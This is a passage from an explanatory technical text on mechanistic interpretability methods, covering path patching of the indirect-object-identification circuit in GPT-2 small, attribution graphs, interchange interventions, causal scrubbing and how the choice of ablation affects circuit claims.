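| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | END | Name movers' queries | Patching this route leaves the name movers' attention unchanged |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) and induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | S2 | S-inhibition heads' values | Patching has no effect through the values |
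| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | S1+1 | Induction heads' keys | Patching has no effect through the keys |

On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the name movers had failed this check, they might still have affected the logits, but not by copying names.

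Patching the four S-inhibition heads' route into the name movers' queries shifted attention from the correct name towards S1. This is good evidence that the queries matter, but not that they are the only route. Wang and colleagues did not trace what feeds the name movers' keys or values. They reasoned that the values simply copy the names, and that the correct name comes too early in the sentence for its key to carry much information about the task.

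They tested all three routes into the S-inhibition heads (queries, keys and values), which attend mostly from END to S2. The values mattered most, and the queries had no significant effect. The duplicate-token heads helped the model through the values but appear to have worked against the right answer through the keys. A single score for each head would have mixed these two effects.

The duplicate-token heads attend from S2 to S1, while the induction heads attend from S2 to S1+1, the word "went". The induction heads attend there because the previous-token heads record at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" match this record through their keys. Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries at S2, but found no significant effect.

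*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) checked these connections without patching, by dividing credit for the output of a single model run among the components that contributed to it. Over 100 IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, but only 10 among those feeding their keys. Position accounts for part of this contrast, since the S-inhibition heads act at END and the names' keys are earlier in the sentence. The links into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys also ranked in the top three.

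Chen and colleagues left layer 0 out of these rankings, so they checked only one of the two duplicate-token heads. Layer-0 components received high credit whether or not a name repeated, much like a constant added to every prompt. A large contribution therefore does not show that a component matters for the task, so interventions are still needed.

The evidence for the connections is also weaker than that for the list of heads. In path patching, Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers between sender and receiver respond to the change, so an arrow between two heads may include effects that pass through an MLP. When they tested the whole circuit, they replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages but left every connection among the remaining heads intact. This tests whether the listed heads are enough, but not whether information travels between them only along the paths in the diagram.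 To test that, an experimenter would have to feed the counterfactual prompt to every path the diagram omits.

### When the units are learned features

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic use features instead of heads as the main units. They draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and error terms. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

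These graphs describe a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for each prompt, equal to the transcoder's error, and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

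An edge in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's contribution in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For example, the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit pathway but left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. If the size pathways had collapsed too, that would have counted against the claim that they are separate from the last-digit pathway.

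*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that measuring the effect in the original model matters because a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that do not appear there. It concludes that the check is partly independent of the replacement.

The predictions are most accurate over short distances. Across pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Some of their tests were also lenient, because they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which gives a hypothesis several chances to pass. A stricter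 test would fix the layers in advance.

A graph can also omit a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small hand-built network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. In the transcoder's circuit, the second layer does not depend on the first layer's comparisons. Cutting that connection breaks the original network, so the transcoder's circuit is wrong. A test that only changes the inputs and measures the output could miss this error, because the inputs affect the output in both versions.

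Graphs that freeze attention also don't explain where heads attend. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original kind of graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why any head attended to that word. To explain this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They found that features for the name of an aunt or uncle helped attract attention to "Sally". Removing these features from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict common aunts' names instead.

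This makes the key route testable, but the score for one position does not fully explain attention. Positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other words have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they do not yet have an automatic way to identify the ones that matter.

### Enough paths, or all of them

A low unexplained effect shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may use others too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. With five such components, any three can settle the vote. There are ten ways to choose three, and all ten hypotheses would have an unexplained effect of zero, even though each leaves out two components that also take part. The hypothesis that includes all five would also have an unexplained effect of zero.

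This matters for GPT-2 small, which has spare heads that copy names when the main name movers are ablated. A researcher who claims to have found every path must look for other paths that could do the same job. Path patching also doesn't show what information the important paths carry, such as the repeated name or its position.

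## Variables and computation: what a component represents and does

Researchers often give components labels such as "duplicate detector". Such a label suggests a job but doesn't specify the component's output, so it is hard to say which experiment would contradict it. A testable version names a causal variable, the values it can take, the rule that computes it and its location in the network.

### From a label to a variable

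In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads act at S2, the second "John". "These heads detect the duplicate" could mean at least three things. The heads might record whether the current name occurred earlier, which name it is, or where it first occurred. All three variables would sit in the same place, the heads' output at S2, and ablating the heads would harm the model in each case. The variables make different predictions if we replace the heads' output with their output on another prompt:

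| Variable | Possible values | Prompt with other names in the same positions | Prompt where the repeated name first occurs in the other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the name is repeated | Yes or no | No change | No change |
| Which name is repeated | Any name | Change | No change |
| Where that name first occurred | A position in the sentence | No change | Change |

The "whether" variable predicts no change in either case because every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name. When Wang and colleagues tested these heads, changing positions had a large effect and changing names had almost none, so only the third row matches the results.

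We can now replace the label with the claim that, at S2, the output of heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 holds the position of the earlier token that matches the current one. This claim could still be wrong in its details, but we know what would count against it.

### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a general method. The first step is to write the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The next is to propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a place in the network. The last step, called an interchange intervention, is to give one variable the value it has on another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether their outputs still match.

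Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

The alignment places $S_1$ at a location $L_1$ in the network and $w$ at another location, $L_2$. To test the claim about $S_1$, we use $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base input and $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source of the replacement:

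1. Run the algorithm on the source input. The partial sum is $4 + 5 = 9$.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set $S_1$ to 9. The answer changes from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$.
3. Run the network on the source input and store its activations at $L_1$.
4. Run the network on the base input with those activations at $L_1$. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If $L_1$ held only the first number, and the second reached the output by another route, the network would output $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. It would output 15 if $L_1$ held the sum of all three numbers, and 6 if later layers didn't use $L_1$ at all. An ablation would have shown only that the answer gets worse.

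A single success could be luck, so the full claim covers every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the algorithm and the network agree on all of them, and also on the corresponding test for $w$, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This means that each variable has its own separate set of neurons, and changing those neurons has the same effect as changing the variable. The alignment is an essential part of the claim because agreement under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

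An alignment also has to specify how to read a variable's value from the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a small hand-built network. Two of its neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Together they hold the variable "the first two inputs are equal", whose value is "yes" when the neurons have the same activation. Neither neuron holds it alone. For example, the first neuron outputs 0 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, as it does when the inputs are equal.

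### Scoring partial agreement

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair of inputs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N^{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = C^{V \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\right]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs of test $i$. $C^{V \leftarrow s_i}$ is the algorithm with variable $V$ set to its value on the source input, and $N^{L \leftarrow s_i}$ is the network with the activations at $L$ set to their values on the source input. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

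IIA needs a baseline, because some swaps should not change the answer. In the addition example, 6.7% of random pairs have the same partial sum. A network that adds correctly but never uses $L_1$ would therefore score 6.7%. If a variable has two equally common values and determines the answer, an unused location scores 50%. To avoid crediting a location for swaps that should change nothing, Geiger and colleagues singled out pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

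They applied the method to a BERT language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "not". They hypothesized that the network computes the relation between matching phrases and then combines these relations. Among 1,000 examples, they looked for the largest subset in which every swap worked in both directions, rather than averaging over pairs. For most phrases they found a substantial subset in BERT, and a much smaller one in a network that did worse on the task. They used only examples that the network classified correctly, so the analysis explains only BERT's correct answers.

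The same study shows why reading a variable from the activations is not enough to show that the network uses it as the algorithm requires. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. For the relation between two noun phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few. The information was present in many locations, but in most of them it didn't affect the answer in the way the algorithm required.

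A failed interchange intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one because it refutes only the combination of algorithm and alignment, and the alignment alone may be wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the method, since testing the wrong alignments may miss a structure that is there. A hypothesis should therefore specify how many locations the researcher will search before giving up on the algorithm.

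### Two variables in the same heads

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. We can write two causal models of how they do it. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the two names in the first clause, in order. In the position model, a variable $P$ records whether the repeated name came first or second in that clause, and the model outputs the name in the other position. In the token model, a variable $T$ holds the repeated name itself, and the model outputs whichever of $n_1$ and $n_2$ is not $T$.

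On normal IOI prompts, both models always choose the right name. To separate them, Wang and colleagues changed the original prompts in three ways:

- Replace both names with random ones, keeping the pattern of repetition. $P$ stays the same, but $T$ becomes a name that does not occur in the original sentence.
- Swap the names in the first clause, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". $T$ is still "John", but $P$ changes from second to first.
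- Change the subject of the second clause, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both variables change.

By combining these changes, they obtained every mixture of an original or inverted position with an original, random or inverted name. They then ran the model on the original prompts, replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on the altered prompts, and measured the average logit difference:

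| Name signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both single-variable hypotheses fail. If the heads carried only the name, inverting the position would leave the logit difference at 3.55, but it fell to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. If they carried only the position, using random names would also leave the logit difference at 3.55, but it fell to 2.45.

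Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a formula in which the two signals add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. The position signal is more than twice as strong as the name signal.

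The formula fits quite well, but its predictions are too low in all six cases, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error from 0.28 to 0.10. The model's output seems to be biased slightly toward the right name regardless of either signal, perhaps because some information bypasses these heads. An additive rule with no constant is therefore slightly wrong, even though both variables are real.

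The upstream heads supply almost none of the name signal. The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, where the name is repeated, so they could copy it directly from there.

The values of the position variable are less clear. It could be an absolute position, such as "fourth token", a distance back from S2, or the order of the names ("first name" or "second name"). Wang and colleagues tested absolute position by patching in output from prompts with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of the name but kept the distance between them. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it, so absolute position does not seem to matter. They expect that most of the signal is a relative distance, but this experiment can't distinguish distance from order. Patching in output from prompts with extra words between the two occurrences could. If the variable is a distance, the name movers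 should avoid the wrong position and the logit difference should change, whereas it should stay the same if the variable is the order of the names.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a particular change in a variable has the predicted effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation in 2022, takes the opposite approach. It makes every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right, and then measures how much worse the model performs. A hypothesis consists of:

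- A model graph $G$, which divides the network's computation into nodes.
- An interpretation graph $I$, which shows the proposed algorithm.
- A correspondence $c$, which maps each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

The correspondence determines which activations are interchangeable. If a node represents a variable, we may replace its activation with one from any input on which that variable has the same value. If the interpretation leaves a node out, we may replace its activation with one from any input.

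The toy example is a network that receives three numbers and computes whether the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results with "or", and node C doesn't matter.

Suppose the network is processing $(5, 6, 7)$. Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, we may replace A's activation with its value on $(8, 0, 4)$. We may do the same for D, because the answer is "yes" for both inputs. But we may not do this for B, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input.

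Suppose that B actually checks the third number, and the network usually answers correctly because the second and third numbers usually agree in the data. On $(1, 6, 7)$ the network correctly answers "yes". The hypothesis allows us to replace B's activation with the one from $(0, 5, 0)$, since 6 and 5 are both greater than 3. B then outputs "no", A still outputs "no", and the network gives the wrong answer, so the hypothesis fails. If the second and third numbers always agreed in the data, swapping B's whole activation would not reveal the mistake. But the hypothesis also implies that B ignores the third number, so we could still expose the mistake by feeding B a third number from a random input while keeping the second.

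The full algorithm makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a reference input at random and start at the output.
2. For each earlier node that the hypothesis calls important, choose a random input that gives the corresponding variable the same value.
3. For the nodes that it calls unimportant, choose one random input and take all their activations from it.
4. Repeat this for the nodes that feed into each important node, until reaching the inputs.
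5. Compute the output from these mixed activations and score it against the reference input's label.

The result is an average over many such runs. A high score shows which distinctions matter, but it may not show exactly what a node stores. In the toy example, if A passed on the number itself and D compared it with 3, replacing 5 with 8 would still leave the answer unchanged.

### Why more specific claims score lower

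Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" isn't. The researchers thought that it used two checks. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 reads from right to left and checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. They tested three claims:

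- Claim 1: these three heads pass the results of their checks directly to the output, and no other direct contribution matters.
- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only their input at the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has already recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
- Claim 3: head 2.1 uses its input at every position, and what matters at each one is whether the check fails there.

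| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Claims 2 and 3 each add detail to a different part of claim 1, so the 88% and 84% are separate results and not successive steps.

Specific claims score lower because they permit more replacements, often in several layers at once, and each replacement can expose an error. Claim 3 is especially demanding because it allows the experimenter to take head 2.1's input at each of up to 40 positions from a different string. The head classifies a string as unbalanced if it detects a failure at any position, so a small mistake in the definition of the check can change the answer. When the researchers adjusted that definition to match how an earlier head distributes its attention, the score for this part rose from 77% to 84%.

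We should not choose between hypotheses by score alone. The hypothesis that "the whole network computes whether the string is balanced" scores 100% because it permits only swaps between strings with the same label, but it explains nothing about the mechanism. A detailed hypothesis that scores 72% may be more informative than a vague one that scores 93%.

A hypothesis can also score high with the wrong variable. The researchers first tested a version of claim 1 in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers, without looking at the first parenthesis. It recovered 88%, which gave no obvious sign that anything was missing. The variables with and without the first-parenthesis check agree on most strings, so random swaps rarely distinguish them. The researchers found the problem only by comparing this version with the better one, which recovered 93%.

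Adding detail to a hypothesis can also raise its score. When the researchers split head 2.1's input into several parts and replaced each part separately, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They did not consider this a real improvement, because mixing parts from different strings had diluted signals that the hypothesis did not account for. They suggest letting a critic choose among the permitted swaps, so that a hypothesis would have to hold up under the most damaging ones.

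The percentages also depend on the scale. For this model, 100% means the original performance and 0% means the performance after shuffling the answers among the strings. The scrubbed model scored 72% on that scale, but its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.22. Always predicting a 26% chance that the string is balanced, which is the true frequency in the data, would give a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse than this constant guess because some of its confident predictions were badly wrong. One of the authors later admitted to being confused about what such numbers mean. A threshold for passing is of little use unless we also know how a trivial strategy would score.

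### Why the permitted mappings must be stated

So far, each variable has had its own heads or neurons, but networks often mix variables together. Suppose one neuron holds $p + t$ and another holds $p - t$. Swapping either neuron changes both $p$ and $t$. But half the sum of the two neurons is $p$ and half their difference is $t$, so we can separate the variables by choosing new axes for the space of activations.

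Distributed alignment search automatically learns a rotation of a layer's activations such that a few of the new coordinates behave like the proposed variable. The experimenter rotates the activations, replaces those coordinates with their values on the source input, and rotates back. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that a rotation was needed for a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation ("same" or "different"). An earlier study had found no set of neurons that matched the variables of the obvious algorithm, but rotating the activations revealed them.

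If rotations are allowed, we might also allow curved, non-linear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this goes too far. Without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, given some mild assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information is lost.
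- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.

Each input leaves a unique trace in the activations. A flexible enough mapping can identify the input from that trace, compute what the algorithm would output, and set an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Every algorithm for the task aligns with the network under some such mapping, so no experiment could refute the claim that a particular algorithm does.

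Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with IOI in the Pythia language models. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. They learned non-linear mappings with a reversible neural network and tested them on held-out prompts. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights. They also reached near-perfect scores throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, which only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the mappings scored well even when it didn't.

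Linear mappings gave more plausible results than unrestricted ones. They came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favours linear representations, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so a learned linear mapping may perform part of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted mappings a dilemma, because linear mappings may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted ones can find variables that play no part in how the network works.

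Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a stated class of permitted mappings. They would even say that a network implements an algorithm under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping gives real control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and a contrived mapping gives little reason to expect that it will.

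This reply doesn't remove the problem, but it is useful because it shifts the problem to predictions about new inputs, which can fail. Sutter and colleagues found that their learned non-linear mapping for IOI had a low IIA on test prompts when the training and test prompts used different sets of names. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. Testing on new prompts with familiar names had not revealed this.

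Starting with linear mappings is also reasonable, because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, so a variable the network uses may well be encoded that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding. However, they cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using the size of a vector to record a symbol's place. A linear mapping is therefore an assumption that could be wrong.

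*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different limit, allowing linear maps to and from a representation only if they never lengthen a vector, which prevents them from amplifying a faint signal. Whatever the limit, a researcher should state it before the search, along with the number of coordinates each variable may use. A failed search counts against the combination of the algorithm and that kind of encoding, so the algorithm may still be right with a different encoding. It also makes sense to repeat the search on a network with random weights, because a high score there would show that the mapping can succeed without training.

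A full claim about the IOI position variable might be that one coordinate of the S-inhibition heads' combined output, found by a linear mapping, encodes the order of the names. We would fit the mapping on half of the names and require an IIA of at least 90% on the other half, counting only pairs for which the predicted answer changes. The same procedure should fall well short of 90% on a randomly initialised GPT-2 small. These thresholds are only examples, but a claim in this form could fail in several ways.

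### Testing variables and rules together

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, includes a common test for methods that locate variables. Each method receives a causal model and must find features of a language model's activations that match a given variable. Interchange interventions determine the score. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the desired answers, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, so a feature with a convincing description is not necessarily a better place to locate a variable than a neuron.

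Sometimes an algorithm describes a network on only some inputs. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two on some inputs and the last two on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger learn which of several simple causal models to use for each input. On versions of GPT-2 small that they trained on two toy tasks, these combinations described the networks more accurately than single models did. They also found a trade-off between the number of inputs a hypothesis explains and its IIA on those inputs. Because a researcher could assign every awkward input to whichever model fits, the claim stays falsifiable only if they fix the rule for assigning inputs to models before testing on new inputs.

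*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations: An Axiomatic Approach* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation as a series of steps, each corresponding to part of the network. To deal with errors that build up between steps, it sets out conditions that the interpretation must approximately satisfy. Each step must match its part of the network when both receive equivalent inputs. The steps up to any point, run in sequence from the original input, must also match the network up to that point. Finally, replacing part of the network with the corresponding steps must leave the final output nearly unchanged.

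Steps that pass their individual tests can still fail when tested together. In the parenthesis model, two detailed claims recovered 88% and 84% separately but 72% together, so the losses roughly added up. Similarly, in an IOI hypothesis, the upstream heads may record a position correctly in most prompts, and the S-inhibition heads may usually respond to it correctly, but the whole chain can still fail more often than either step. A written hypothesis therefore needs a permitted error for each rule and another for the complete algorithm.

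## Choosing the intervention and the metric

A permitted error of 10% means little until we know what the experimenter replaced, what they replaced it with and how they measured the output. These choices also determine which claim the experiment tests. "Head 9.9 matters for IOI" could mean that the model needs some output from the head, that it needs the part of the output that varies between prompts, or that it needs the head to carry the right name, and a different experiment could refute each of these claims.

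### What each replacement removes

We can write a head's output on prompt $x$ as $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling ablation inserts the head's output on another prompt, so it keeps the average but replaces $\delta(x)$ with the other prompt's deviation.

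Suppose a head adds 9 along some direction on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half. Zero ablation changes its output by 9 or 11, mean ablation by 1, and resampling by 0 or 2. A large effect from zero ablation may show only that later layers depend on a value near 10. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason, and found its results noisy. Mean ablation has a smaller version of this problem, since the head never outputs exactly 10. Resampling inserts a value that the head produces, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt.

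| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing | The model needs some output from this component |
| Average over a reference set | Whatever varies within the set | Whatever is constant within the set | The model needs what varies |
| Output on a random prompt | The match with the current prompt | Constant information, plus details of the wrong prompt | The output has to fit the current prompt |
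| Output after adding noise to some input tokens | An unknown share of the information in those tokens | The rest of the prompt | The component's effect depends on those tokens in some way |
| Output on a matched counterfactual prompt | The chosen difference between the prompts | Everything the prompts share | The component carries that difference |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that two of these tests, resampling and zero ablation, can give opposite results on a network whose algorithm is known. The network is a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every prompt, so resampling has no effect and the connection seems irrelevant. Zero ablation removes the positions,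 so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because the model needs the connection but the connection carries nothing that varies between prompts.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the harm from each across grammatical tasks. The two measures of harm had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models, whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations were often further from zero.

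Even a good replacement value can itself damage the model's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the prompt, from "spoofing", which inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, this did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so most of the damage from the usual methods came from their replacement values. However, Li and Janson fit the constant to IOI prompts, so it may preserve information they all share, such as that a name should come next. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model could do without the component entirely.

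### Why IOI uses sentences with three names

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so the choice of set is part of the claim. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three different names that they also used for path patching, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is useful for the task.

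They took a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. These averages preserve the grammar and the information that the next word should be a name. Their test therefore covers how the model selects between names, but not how it determines that a name should come next.

A matched counterfactual prompt makes the claim even narrower, and its details affect which heads an experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched one head at a time. When their counterfactual changed only the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses which name is the answer, they detected one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, which are the names these heads copy, almost every version of the method detected all three.

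Adding noise gives the experimenter less control than using a matched counterfactual. With the counterfactual, the name movers behaved normally and put most of their attention on the new right answer. With noise added to the second "John", they split their attention, 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference with the counterfactual, but only 49% of it with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations that never occurred in training. They call their evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer real prompts where suitable ones exist.

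### Recognising a number or carrying its value

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used both methods on GPT-2 small, with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-" and numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. To find out which heads use the first number, they gave one head at a time an altered prompt and the rest of the model the original. They altered the prompt by either adding noise to the number or replacing it with a different one.

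| Heads given the altered prompt | Numerical completions with noise | Numerical completions with another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The experiment separates two claims about heads 5.6 and 6.1. The first is that they help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. If they do, noise should lead to fewer numerical completions, because it can make the token stop looking like a number, but substituting another number should not. Both predictions held. The second claim is that the heads carry the number's value. If they do, substituting another number should change which number the model predicts, but for these two heads it hardly did. The same substitution in all heads at once changed the predicted numbers a great deal, so the method can detect heads that carry the value.

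Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present the first claim as speculation that the results support. Noise may also have disrupted the heads in some unrelated way. A cleaner test would be to give the heads a real prompt with an ordinary word in place of the number and check whether numerical completions still fall.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can run in two directions. Noising, which need not involve random noise, puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising gives evidence about whether a component is necessary and denoising about whether it is sufficient, and that neither property implies the other.

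Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A third component, C, combines their outputs, and the behaviour occurs when C is 1.

| Experiment | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | C falls to 0 | C stays at 1 |
| Corrupt A and B in the clean run | C falls to 0 | C falls to 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | C stays at 0 | C rises to 1 |
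| Restore A and B in the corrupted run | C rises to 1 | C rises to 1 |

Corrupting one component at a time (noising) misses both inputs to an OR gate, because each is sufficient but not necessary. Restoring one component at a time (denoising) misses both inputs to an AND gate, because each is necessary but not sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the two methods, attributing connections that only noising finds to AND gates and those that only denoising finds to OR gates.

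The name movers behave partly like inputs to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This result refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task without the name movers, but not the claim that it normally uses them.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. In an invented circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already includes the result of the head's work. This shows that the activation is enough to produce the answer, but the neuron still needs the head to compute it.

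To test whether a circuit is sufficient, an experimenter can run the clean prompt and replace everything outside the circuit. This is stricter than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, where clean information can also reach the output through connections that the hypothesis leaves out. But it replaces most of the model, so the result depends heavily on the choice of replacement. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the components under study preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was replaced with zeros, and in 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. Removing those components instead gave results that agreed to within seven percentage points across the three usual replacements.

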